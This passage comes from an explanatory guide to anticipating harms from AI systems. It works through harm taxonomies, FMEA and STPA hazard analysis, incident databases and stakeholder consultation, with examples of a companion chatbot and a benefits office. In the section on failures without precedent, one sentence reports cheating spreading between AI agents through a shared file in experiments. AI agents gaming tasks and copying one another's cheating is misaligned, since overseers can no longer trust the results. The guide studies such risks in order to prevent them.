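The question about values helps the team find harms that nobody complains about. Suppose a client with dementia comes to believe that the app is a woman who lives nearby. The client is happier, and her answers on a loneliness questionnaire improve. A team that looks only for distress will find nothing wrong, but one that has listed honesty as a value at stake will have to decide whether her false belief is acceptable. Values can also conflict. The app needs a long memory to make clients feel known, but storing details such as the daughter's debts puts privacy at risk.

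When the team considers the first month of use, it might ask whether a client enjoys the conversations, but when it considers ten years, it has to ask whether she still has anyone else to talk to and what happens to her if the company stops running the app.

The question about pervasiveness covers harms that appear only when many people use a system. For example, a lunch club might need 20 members to pay for its hall and have 26. The club can survive if six members leave to stay at home and talk to the app. If a seventh leaves, it closes, and the remaining 19 lose it even if none of them has ever used a chatbot. A review that looked at members one at a time would have found no harm to the club from the first six departures.

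Teams probably skip these last two questions most often. Fröhling and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on the future of human–computer interaction, which found that researchers rarely looked 10 to 50 years ahead and seldom examined effects that cascade through politics, the economy and the law. Start-ups preparing to launch a product have less time for such questions than researchers do.

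### Where the method breaks down

A general-purpose language model has no single context to analyse. The same model may write code for one user and comfort a widower. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) note in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* that large generative models are especially hard to evaluate for harms because they perform different tasks across many uses. They add that lists of harms for one type of model are of limited help to people who build products, because a product may combine several models and the harm depends heavily on how the product is used.

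The best reply is to analyse the product instead of the model. NIST observes that a system's risks are easier to map when its task is clear and narrow, and "company for adults on the befriending list" is much narrower than "conversation". The model's developer can still tell customers what the model does badly. NIST also publishes profiles that adapt its framework to a technology or sector. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for one on critical infrastructure.

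This reply works less well when people talk to a general assistant directly rather than through a product built on it, as many lonely people will. Only the assistant's developer can then do the analysis. The developer could study how people use the assistant and analyse the most common uses one at a time. This is worth doing, but it will miss harms in rare uses, and a rare use of a very popular assistant may still involve many people.

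Even a developer with a single product often doesn't know where its customers use it. NIST acknowledges that people responsible for one part of an AI system's life often can't fully see or control the other parts, so others' later decisions can undermine their good intentions. The app refers people in crisis to the council's office, but the start-up may not know when the office closes, and the council may not know about the referrals.

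The developer and deployer can share the work if the developer writes its assumptions as conditions for the deployer to confirm. The start-up would write, "Someone reads urgent alerts within ten minutes, day and night", and the council would have to confirm this before launch or say that it can't. At Kenwood High School, a useful condition would have been that everyone who receives an alert also sees its cancellation. This arrangement is weak because it relies on the developer to think of each condition, and a deployer that wants the product has a reason to confirm things it hasn't checked.

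The way people use a system also changes after release. Tantalaki and colleagues describe deployment bias, which arises when people use a model in a different context from the one it was designed for, often by letting a tool meant to assist them act on its own. The council could similarly end up replacing its weekly calls with the app without deciding to. It might introduce the app alongside the calls, but if a few volunteers retire and nobody recruits replacements, the app could be all that some clients have two years later.

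The usual remedy is to repeat the analysis when something changes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Anticipate impacts* distinguishes changes in the project, such as a new choice of variables or algorithm, from changes around it, such as new laws or shifts in how people behave. Some of these changes are hard to miss, but the council's drift involves no single event that the team would notice. The team therefore also needs to set numerical triggers before launch, while nobody has a stake in the result. It might agree to redo the analysis if average use passes two hours a day, or if the number of volunteers falls by a fifth. These triggers will catch only the kinds of drift that someone thought to measure.

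Choosing the boundary is the hardest problem, because the analysis will miss any harm outside it, however carefully the team works. The start-up has good reasons to stop at the conversation, which it understands and controls. It also has an interest in stopping there, because it can then treat the lunch club as somebody else's concern. But a wider boundary takes more time, involves more guesswork and can distract the team from an urgent fault, such as the unanswered crisis line, with speculation about the town's social life.

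No boundary is neutral, but a team can make its choice easier to challenge by listing what it left out, why, and who could look into it. It can also briefly repeat the exercise with a wider boundary, and move the original one if that would change a decision. A wider boundary probably would change a decision about the companion chatbot, because the council might then offer the app only to people on the waiting list and keep the volunteers for everyone else.

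This still leaves harms that many separate projects cause together. The Alan Turing Institute advises teams to ask what their project would add to the effects of similar ones. Its example is behavioural nudging, which may look harmless in one project but amount to mass manipulation across many. The start-up can ask this about companion apps, but it doesn't know its competitors' plans, and it could truthfully answer that its own share of the harm is small. A regulator or a national funder of befriending services would be better placed to do this analysis because it can look at all the apps at once.

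## Working from past failures: harm lists, hazard analysis and incident records

A context analysis gives a team a list of people and circumstances, but the team still has to think of what could go wrong. It can get ideas from past failures. Researchers have sorted reported harms into lists, safety engineers have developed procedures for tracing how accidents happen, and several organisations keep public records of incidents involving AI.

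### Harm taxonomies as prompts

A harm taxonomy is a structured list of kinds of harm. Shelby and colleagues built theirs from 172 articles and frameworks about algorithmic systems, and grouped the harms into five classes. Applied to the council's companion chatbot, the classes might prompt these ideas:

| Class | What it covers | Possible harm from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning or erasing social groups | The app assumes that a gay widower's late partner was a woman |
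| Allocative | Unequal loss of opportunities, money or services | The council gives app users the lowest priority for a volunteer, and most of them are disabled |
| Quality of service | Worse performance for some groups | The app misunderstands a client whose speech is slurred after a stroke |
| Interpersonal | Damage to relationships, privacy, health or a person's sense of control | A son who set up the account reads what his mother said about him |
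| Societal | Damage to politics, culture, the economy, the environment or shared knowledge | Councils across the country stop funding befriending services because an app is cheaper |

Shelby and colleagues recommend thinking about harms in relation to a specific use. The team can ask how each class of harm might affect each person on its stakeholder list. It should write down a specific event, such as the son reading his mother's conversations, so that it can see what to fix, in this case the account settings.

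One harm can also lead to another. Research cited in Shelby's review found that speech recognition got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Having to repeat a sentence takes a speaker little time, but the same errors may keep an applicant from getting a job if an employer uses the software on video applications.

Tantalaki and colleagues used the five classes in a more formal exercise. They wrote short stories about biased systems for hiring and medical diagnosis, then asked people and a language model which harms could follow. The answers varied with the setting and the role of the person affected, which is a reason to work through the list separately for each person. But the answers were opinions about plausible harms, and nobody checked them against real cases.

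*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes three layers at which a team can look for evidence of a possible harm, using misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, testers measure how often the system makes false statements. At the human interaction layer, researchers study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is using the system and how the product presents its output. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on public knowledge and trust, which depend partly on whether fact-checkers and other reliable sources exist.

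A tester could count the chatbot's wrong answers about medicines in an afternoon, but finding out whether clients act on those answers would require observing or interviewing them. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found few beyond the capability layer. Coverage was patchy even for familiar harms. Of the 83 evaluations of representational harms they found, 60 covered only text, and 17 percent dealt with binary gender and occupation. A developer could have run many of these tests without learning how its system portrayed old people or religious minorities.

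A list can also narrow a team's attention. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy could limit imagination and distract people from other harms, and that it rests mostly on English-language research with a Western outlook. A list's headings probably also affect what a team notices. Misinformation is one of six main areas in Weidinger's taxonomy, but in Shelby's it is part of a sub-type of societal harm. Quality of service is a main class in Shelby's taxonomy but has no heading of its own among Weidinger's six. A team can reduce this narrowing by writing down its own concerns before it reads any list.

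### Scoring failures one at a time

A taxonomy suggests what harm might occur but not how a system would cause it. Safety engineers have methods for working this out. One of the oldest is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s. The team divides a system or process into parts and asks how each part could fail, what would happen, why, and how anyone would notice. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the scores:

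risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag housing benefit claims that may be wrong. A caseworker can suspend a flagged claimant's payments while the office investigates. The team might score two possible failures like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags an eligible claimant | 8 | 5 | 3 | 120 |
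| The letter about the suspension goes to an old address | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |

The misdirected letter is less common, but it ranks higher because the office is unlikely to notice it. A claimant who never received the letter won't reply, and the office may take the silence as a sign of fraud.

A high detection score has to mean that a failure is hard to detect. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) labels the scale the other way round, from least to most likely to be detected. If the benefits office scored detection that way, the flagged claimant would get 8 × 5 × 8 = 320 and the misdirected letter 8 × 3 × 2 = 48, so the office would rank the letter last even though it is the hidden failure.

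The numbers can also look more precise than the team's knowledge justifies. One practitioner told Rismani's group that some harms might be 10 percent likely or 90 percent likely, and nobody could tell which. If the office can't decide whether the letter deserves an occurrence score of 1 or 5, the letter's priority number could be anywhere from 72 to 360, so it could rank below or above the other failure.

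Multiplying the scores can also hide rare disasters. A failure that scores the maximum of 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection has a combined score of 40, while a nuisance that scores 3, 5 and 5 has one of 75. It is safer to review every very severe failure separately, whatever its combined score.

Language models can speed up the drafting. But *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, reports that they score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently and that people need to check the results.

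Recent work has also widened what counts as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) covers organisational problems, such as unclear escalation paths and automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a computer), as well as poor communication between AI agents. This makes FMEA more useful for social settings, but the analysis still starts from individual parts or functions, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes. Some harms occur even when every part does roughly what its designers expected.

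### Tracing how control fails

The Kenwood police stop was a harm of this kind, because someone who could still act on the alert did not hear about the cancellation. The engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such problems. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, whether or not any part has broken.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the method to AI. The analysis begins with losses, which occur when something a stakeholder values is violated. Engineers usually worry about deaths and damage to property, but *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, includes loss of fairness among its examples. At the benefits office, one loss would be that an eligible claimant can't pay the rent. Another would be that public money goes to people who aren't entitled to it.

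A hazard is a condition that could lead to a loss and that the team has some power to prevent. Here, one hazard is that an eligible claimant has not received housing benefit by the day rent is due. The office can control whether the payment arrives on time, but not whether the landlord evicts the claimant.

The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls whom and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, an organisation or an algorithm. The head of benefits sets the score at which the model flags a claim, and receives monthly figures. The model sends scores to caseworkers. A caseworker suspends or resumes payments, and the claimant sends back documents.

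Next, the team looks for unsafe control actions. For each action in the diagram, it considers four ways in which the action could cause a hazard. For the caseworker's power to suspend payments, these might be:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The caseworker doesn't act when necessary | Payments continue to a claimant who moved away a year ago |
| The caseworker acts when it is harmful | The caseworker suspends an eligible claimant's payments because of a high score alone |
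| The caseworker acts at the wrong time | The suspension begins the day before rent is due, so the claimant has no time to reply |
| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | The suspension continues after the claimant has proved eligibility |

A full description includes the controller, the action, what is wrong with it, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. For the last row, the team would write that a caseworker keeps a suspension in place too long, after the claimant has sent proof, leaving an eligible person without housing benefit when rent is due.

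The team then asks why a sensible caseworker would do this, and writes a loss scenario for each plausible reason. The documents may go to a shared mailbox, with nothing on the caseworker's screen to show that they have arrived. The caseworker may believe the model recalculates the score when new evidence comes in, when it calculates each score only once. Or the monthly figures may count every suspended payment as money saved, so the head of benefits sees long suspensions as a success.

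Each scenario leads to a safety requirement. The screen has to show new documents, caseworkers have to know how old a score is, and the monthly figures have to include eligible people whose payments the office stopped. The office could also resume payments automatically after ten days unless a caseworker records a reason not to.

None of these changes makes the model more accurate. A more accurate model would flag fewer eligible people, but those it flagged would wait just as long. STPA is well suited to finding this kind of problem, though it doesn't estimate how often the problem will occur. Its results also depend heavily on the losses chosen at the start. If the office had listed only fraud as a loss, it might have stopped at the first row of the table.

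### What happened when researchers tried these methods on AI

For the 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees liked the structure of both methods. Many said that FMEA would need a separate account of the social setting. They found STPA better at showing how people and software interact, but less familiar and harder to adopt. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Others said that product teams are rewarded for launching, so a careful analysis can look like an obstacle. These were first impressions, formed after an introduction of about five minutes to each method.

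*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes a more practical test of both methods, on software that generates images from text. The team analysed how a company prepares the training data, how it combines the image model with other models, and how artists use the product. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight specialists. The team found social and ethical problems as well as technical ones, even though they had little information about the model itself. This is encouraging for deployers, who often can't inspect the models they buy. But the study did not test whether the same people would have found as much in an unstructured discussion of the same length.

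In the 2024 study, Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three very different systems: a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and an image generator for storyboards. The main steps worked for all three, but the researchers had to adapt them for models that are opaque, act autonomously or produce complex outputs. STPA involves working out how a controller makes decisions, which nobody may know in detail for a large neural network. *RL-STPA* (2026) likewise reinterprets the steps for systems that learn by trial and error. People are also less likely to agree on what counts as a loss when the question is whether an image is demeaning than when it is a plane crash.

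The best evidence that STPA can prevent incidents comes from ordinary software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months to find threats to a service's reliability. Google concluded that finding the defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google made this judgement in hindsight, and outages are easier to define than social harms, but the pilot suggests that a small team can get useful results.

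The effort required is still a serious obstacle for less critical products. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using language models for some of the work. Both methods also assume that the team knows where people will use the system, which makes them harder to apply to general-purpose models. Neither method is designed to settle whether a system should exist. Rismani's 2022 study gives the example of software that classifies people by gender. An analysis might make the software slightly safer, but it would not answer the objection that no machine should classify people this way.

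### Searching old incidents

Incident databases record actual cases. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near harms, and AIAAIC documents incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. A team can search them for incidents involving similar products and ask what circumstances made each one possible, whether its own product shares them, and what would prevent a repeat.

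The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate reports from the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels of severity (*Harm Taxonomy* page). These ratings help a team find the worst cases quickly. But because the tracker rates incidents one at a time, it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

Searching is difficult when a team doesn't know what to look for. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed to make browsing easier. It uses a language model to find and summarise accounts of technology's undesirable consequences in online articles, then sorts them by the part of life they affect, such as health or politics. The researchers checked 50 summaries and found that 42 were accurate.

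In a study of BLIP, a ready-made collection of undesirable consequences of technology, nine computer scientists listed such consequences for technologies in their own fields. On average, they thought of 6.11 from memory, added 3.88 by searching online, and added another 7.00 with BLIP. BLIP always came last, when the participants had run out of easier ideas, which makes its result more impressive. But they also spent longer with it, and another collection might have helped just as much. The study also showed that experts can think narrowly. One researcher who worked on voice assistants mentioned only problems of equality from memory, but added effects on the economy and social relationships when using BLIP.

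BLIP users still had to decide which examples applied to their own projects. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, describe a system that ranks past incidents by their relevance to a new product. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new technology products. The original version compares a product with an incident on eight features and on the similarity of their descriptions:

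relevance = σ(β₁*m*₁ + … + β₈*m*₈ + β_text × similarity + *b*)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident match on a feature and 0 if they don't. The β values are learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Type of technology has the largest weight (1.178), followed by application domain (1.058). If an incident with no matching features scored 0.10, a match on technology would raise its score to about 0.27, and a match on domain as well would raise it to about 0.51.

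The system learned these weights from 50,000 product–incident pairs that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had rated for relevance. To test the ranking, Tang and colleagues took 50 products that were not in the training data and compared the system's top five incidents for each with those from a simpler method based only on text similarity. GPT-4o judged which incident in each pair was more relevant, with the method behind each one hidden. It chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2 percent. For products from a later period, the rate was 85.3 percent.

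These rates show how often a language model rated one incident as more relevant than another, not how many harms a team foresaw or prevented. GPT-4o also assigned the features and supplied the training ratings, so RiskLens may have done well partly because it had learned to match GPT-4o's ratings. As a check, one researcher judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the answers, which agreed with GPT-4o's in 86 percent of cases. This is reassuring, but people outside the project might have judged differently. Tang's team also didn't compare RiskLens with complete design tools such as Farsight and AHA!, which help people imagine possible harms.

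Some of the matches are plausible but not obvious. RiskLens matched Fryda, a digital wallet, with an incident in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations. The two products have little in common, but both hold information that could hurt people if it leaked. For a business analytics product, however, RiskLens suggested a case about using conversations as training data, and GPT-4o chose the simpler method's suggestion instead. In that case, an insurer's affiliate used AI to cut off care for patients who reportedly still needed it.

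Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with AI experience to sketch a risk assessment for a product, use RiskLens, and then revise the assessment. They rated the revised assessments higher on all 11 measures. But the study had no control group and nobody else graded the assessments, so the extra time alone might explain the improvement.

The participants' criticisms were more informative. One pointed out that an incident about missing consent may not apply to a company that already obtains consent. The researchers used such comments to add 13 features, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and the mechanism of failure. GPT-4o then chose the expanded version over the text-only method in 91.4 percent of comparisons, up from 86.2 percent. The increase is hard to interpret because GPT-4o was applying new criteria drawn from the same comments as the features.

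Even in the expanded version, a matching deployment setting has more than twice the weight of a matching failure mechanism (0.839 against 0.356). This could be a drawback for a team concerned with social harms. The most useful past case for Baltimore's schools might have been one in which a hospital alarm stayed on one nurse's pager after a colleague had cancelled it. This weighting could easily rank that case below a less instructive one about school cameras.

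### Failures without a precedent

These methods are much better at helping people anticipate known kinds of failure in new settings than at revealing new kinds. Shelby and colleagues note that when a type of algorithm is new, there may be little research on its harms to consult. Incident databases have the same problem, because a harm has to happen, or nearly happen, before anyone can report it.

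RiskLens shows how quickly the products can change. Autonomous agents made up 1 percent of the products in its first collection, which ended in October 2024, and 18 percent of those added by June 2026. GPT-4o placed all 755 new products in the old categories, but Tang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the categories fit. A ranking system can always return five old incidents, even when the main danger has no precedent.

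STPA depends less on precedent because the team works from a diagram of its own system. Before anyone had recorded cheating spreading between AI agents, as it did in Vaid's experiments, a team could have marked the agents' shared file on its diagram as a source of feedback and asked what would happen if the file contained a bad example. But someone would still have had to suspect that agents copy one another.

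A team can at least list what is new about its product, such as an unfamiliar group of users or two systems that nobody has combined before. If it finds no relevant incidents for an item, it should treat that item as unexamined and look for evidence elsewhere, starting with the people who know the setting.

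## Stakeholder consultation

In stakeholder consultation, a team asks the people who will use a system or be affected by it what could go wrong and whether it should be built. They often know things that aren't in any diagram or incident database. For example, a benefits office can mark on its control diagram the letter that tells a claimant her benefits have been suspended, but probably only the claimant knows that a neighbour collects her post or that her landlord charges a late fee after three days.

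There is some evidence that this knowledge matters. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) cites research that found that most problems with introducing machine learning in clinics came from a poor fit with clinicians' needs and routines. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes a model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families for risk when someone reports possible child maltreatment. Independent researchers found that the model alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between Black and white children in the rate at which reports led to an investigation. Hotline workers reduced the disparity to 9 percent by looking at each family's wider situation and allowing for the model's limitations.

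Other researchers recorded a more basic objection from families, that the tool treats poverty as a sign that parents are dangerous. Making the model more accurate would not resolve this objection.

### Degrees of participation

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, published a "ladder" that ranked forms of citizen participation by how much power citizens had. A simpler scale with four levels is enough for most AI projects. If the benefits office were still planning its model, the levels would look like this:

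| Form | What the office does | What claimants can change |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Writes to claimants to explain the model | Nothing |
| Consulting | Asks for their views, then decides alone | Whatever the office chooses to change |
| Co-designing | Works out the data, rules and letters with them | The design, usually within a purpose and budget that the office has set |
| Giving a veto | Agrees not to use the model without their consent | Whether the office uses it at all |

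Most projects stay near the top of this table. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes a review of recent academic work in which most projects informed or consulted people and few shared control with them.

Moving further down usually requires participants to have power that the institution can't withdraw at will. Participatory design began partly in Scandinavian workplaces, where unions could support what workers asked for. Pandey and Saxena cite the UTOPIA project, which produced a legal agreement backed by a trade union. A panel of claimants that the benefits office appoints and can dissolve is in a much weaker position.

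### How a consultation works

It matters who chooses the participants, because that choice affects the rest of the consultation. A project manager will tend to invite people she already knows, who may be unusually confident and well disposed towards the office. The office could instead let a tenants' union and an advice charity nominate people, and reserve places for claimants whose payments it has wrongly stopped.

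Allegheny County said in public answers about its tool that community engagement had been a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project. Pandey and Saxena compared this with an evaluation of how the county had introduced the tool, in which the stakeholders were department staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families themselves do not appear as participants in any of the official documents that Pandey and Saxena read.

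Consultation should start before the office signs a contract. *The urban right to AI* (2026) says that people tend to find participation tokenistic when it begins after others have fixed the objectives and the data, and it recommends that cities build participation into commissioning and procurement. At that stage, claimants could still persuade the office to look for people missing out on benefits instead of people who may be receiving too much.

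Participants also need something concrete to react to. Most claimants could comment on a draft suspension letter and a calendar showing when payments would stop, but few could comment on a classification threshold. The office should state expected errors as numbers of people, for example that 40 of every 100 claimants it flags will turn out to be eligible.

*Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) describes workshops in Amsterdam in which 30 residents, mainly older people and representatives of youth organisations, used illustrated cards to discuss AI in the city. Groups worked out what would make a system such as video surveillance acceptable, including what data it would collect, who would benefit and which legal safeguards would apply. They also identified uses they would reject whatever the benefits, such as sensors in private or semi-private spaces.

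The wording of the questions matters too. "What happened the last time a payment was late?" is more likely to uncover a hazard than "Would you like faster decisions?", which encourages people to say yes. The office should also ask whether it ought to use the model at all, because participants may otherwise assume that this is already decided.

Finally, someone has to write down participants' answers. Allegheny's public statement gives the number of meetings but not what people said in them. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", in which institutions record the contributions that fit their categories, such as attendance and coded feedback, and lose the objections that would constrain them most. The office can reduce this risk by logging each objection in the speaker's own words, along with the office's reply, the reason for that reply and who made the decision. Participants should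 be able to correct the log before anyone else relies on it.

### How well other people guess claimants' views

An agency that doesn't ask welfare claimants what they want has to rely on someone else's idea of it. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) used three surveys of 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to test how accurate such ideas are.

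The first survey covered 987 Americans, about a fifth of whom claimed benefits. Participants compared a public servant who would take eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI program that would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5 to 30 percent more claims. They rated 36 such combinations from 0, "definitely a public servant", to 100, "definitely the AI program". Some answered for themselves, and others tried to answer as a member of the other group would.

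The second survey covered 1,462 people in the UK, about half of whom claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. It used a similar design, with 20 combinations. This time, participants who guessed the other group's views earned three pence for every answer within five points of that group's average.

| Result, in points out of 100 | US survey | UK survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' willingness to let AI decide, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 lower | 5.7 lower |
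| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low (not significant) |

In the US survey, non-claimants guessed, on average, that claimants felt much as non-claimants themselves did, so their error was about as large as the real difference between the groups. If claimants' average rating had been 40, non-claimants' own average would have been 45.9 and their guess about claimants 46.4. In the UK, non-claimants had a reason to guess carefully, but their guesses still captured only about a quarter of the difference.

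Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that British non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits, knew a current claimant or expected to claim soon.

A right of appeal also made little difference to people's preferences. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a public summary of the study, says trust rose slightly when participants learned they could appeal to a human. But in the study, the effect on their willingness to let AI decide was not statistically significant.

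In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about accuracy and speed. Claimants estimated fairly well how much non-claimants cared about speed, but underestimated how much they cared about accuracy. This survey is therefore weaker evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them.

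The differences are modest averages from online surveys about hypothetical programs. Dong and colleagues also didn't test caseworkers or welfare advocates, who might guess better than the general public. Even so, the results are a serious problem for consultation by proxy, in which someone else speaks for the people a system affects. In the first two surveys, non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance, so a well-meaning proxy would probably approve a system that claimants like less than the proxy thinks. Speed, which agencies often present as the main benefit, also seems to matter less to claimants than to non-claimants.

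A poll of the whole population would not correct this. In a group like the US sample, where a fifth of people are claimants, the overall average would be about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants' average. An agency that followed the poll would mostly be following the views of people who don't depend on its decisions.

### ECHO and imagined stakeholders

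ECHO, the framework by Tantalaki and colleagues, provides a more structured way to ask about harms, though its first trial also relied on proxies. It links harms to five types of bias. Representation bias occurs when the training data leave some groups out, and measurement bias occurs when the system uses a poor stand-in for what it should measure. Algorithmic bias comes from the model's design, and evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative tests. Deployment bias occurs, for example, when the companion chatbot gradually replaces the volunteers' calls.

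For the trial on medical diagnosis and hiring, GPT-4 suggested stakeholders, and the researchers kept four for each field: the patient or job applicant, marginalised groups of patients or applicants, the developer, and the hospital or company. GPT-4 then helped write 40 short stories, one for each combination of field, bias and stakeholder. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students read two stories each and chose up to two harms per story from a list based on Shelby's taxonomy. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

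The result for each field is an ethical matrix, a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each bias. Each cell lists the harms that at least half of the respondents chose, or the most common choices if no harm reached half. For patients facing algorithmic bias, 80 percent of respondents chose damage to health and well-being. For job applicants facing evaluation bias, 72 percent chose lost opportunities. For measurement bias in diagnosis, respondents chose worse health as the harm to the individual patient, while 79 percent chose stereotyping as the harm to marginalised groups.

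The statistical support is limited, as each story received only about 16 answers on average. For each of the eight pairs of field and stakeholder, the researchers tested whether the choice of harms varied with the type of bias. They found a clear difference only for marginalised patient groups (p = 0.001). Four other pairs met a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, and three did not.

Most of the students were aged 18 to 25 and studied science or technology. Some will have been patients or job applicants, but few will have managed a hospital. Non-claimants guessed claimants' views badly, so students' ideas about what marginalised patients fear need checking with such patients. The researchers also left out societal harms because these are hard to trace to a single design decision, and students could only choose harms from a list, so they could not say that nobody should build the system. A matrix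 like this would be most useful before a consultation, to help a team decide whom to invite and what to ask them.

### What companies do

Official guidance asks for much more participation than companies usually offer. Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted stakeholder involvement to rebalance power over decisions, and 22 wanted it to help anticipate risks. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

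The most common reason for involving stakeholders was to understand their needs, which 58 percent of respondents selected. Only 11 percent chose the reason of giving agency to the people a system affects. Respondents were also much more likely to involve users than anyone else. While 32 percent said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11 percent involved such people. For the general public, 28 percent expected an effect and 4 percent involved them. Respondents were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it.

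Respondents most often named developers, senior executives and company lawyers as the people who decided whom to involve. The usual methods were prototype and usability testing, which take place after a system's purpose is settled. None of the ten interviewees described setting a system's objectives with its users or the people it would affect. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but managers cared only about the company's reputation. "When it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit", the interviewee said.

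The survey's sample was not representative, since 99 of the 130 respondents came from an online panel and described their own experience. But Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies published up to August 2025. Companies have involved users more often since 2023, especially in testing products for faults, but usually late and through intermediaries such as user researchers.

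Some of the obstacles to consultation are practical. Outside experts are expensive, privacy rules limit what developers can show doctors, and restrictions on collecting demographic data make it harder to recruit people from marginalised groups. Few of the studies looked specifically at generative AI, so practice at the companies that build the largest models is less well documented.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how the company consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors about users in distress. The clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the model's responses or advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, than from the older GPT-4o.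 Clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

The consultation appears to have improved the product, and the stakes were high. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company did not release the update until 3 October, after it had launched GPT-5. The clinicians' listed tasks also didn't include approving or stopping a release.

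OpenAI mentions "user research" and data from real conversations, but it doesn't describe consulting people who had been in distress. A psychiatrist can recognise mania in a transcript, but someone who has recovered from a manic episode may be able to explain why she trusted the chatbot over her sister. Questioning people during a crisis could harm them, but a company could ask those who have recovered, and their relatives.

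### Objections to consultation

Critics often point out that the people who attend consultations are not representative. This is a serious problem for measuring how many people support a system, but less of one for finding hazards, because a single person can reveal a hazard. Small groups can still miss rare problems. If 5 percent of claimants share a difficulty, a random group of 30 has a 79 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95³⁰). If 1 percent share it, the chance falls to 26 percent. The office therefore needs to seek out people in unusual circumstances. In Amsterdam, Fontes and Jansen combined workshops for groups that consultations tend to miss with an online survey that received 331 complete responses.

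Consultation can also exploit the people it is supposed to help. *ONION* (2025) describes participation as a kind of work, which organisers may fail to recognise or pay for. Pandey and Saxena quote Tawana Petty, who campaigned for years against facial recognition in Detroit, as saying she was "beyond exhausted". In interviews for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), a study of people AI affects indirectly, participants also found the work frustrating and laborious. The office should pay participants, cover childcare and travel, and read what claimants have already said in complaints and appeals before asking them to repeat it. Payment may make a panel less willing to criticise the office, which is a reason to have an independent charity manage the money.

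A more damaging charge is that institutions consult people so they can say they listened, then carry on as planned. Fontes and Jansen report that Amsterdam's participation exercises often came late and served "consultative or legitimizing purposes". Pandey and Saxena argue that legal requirements don't solve the problem, because officials still decide what counts as participation when they document it. Their evidence shows how official records can leave out important objections. But they studied 22 documents from three cases chosen to illustrate different versions of the problem, so they can't show how often it occurs or what officials learned from the meetings.

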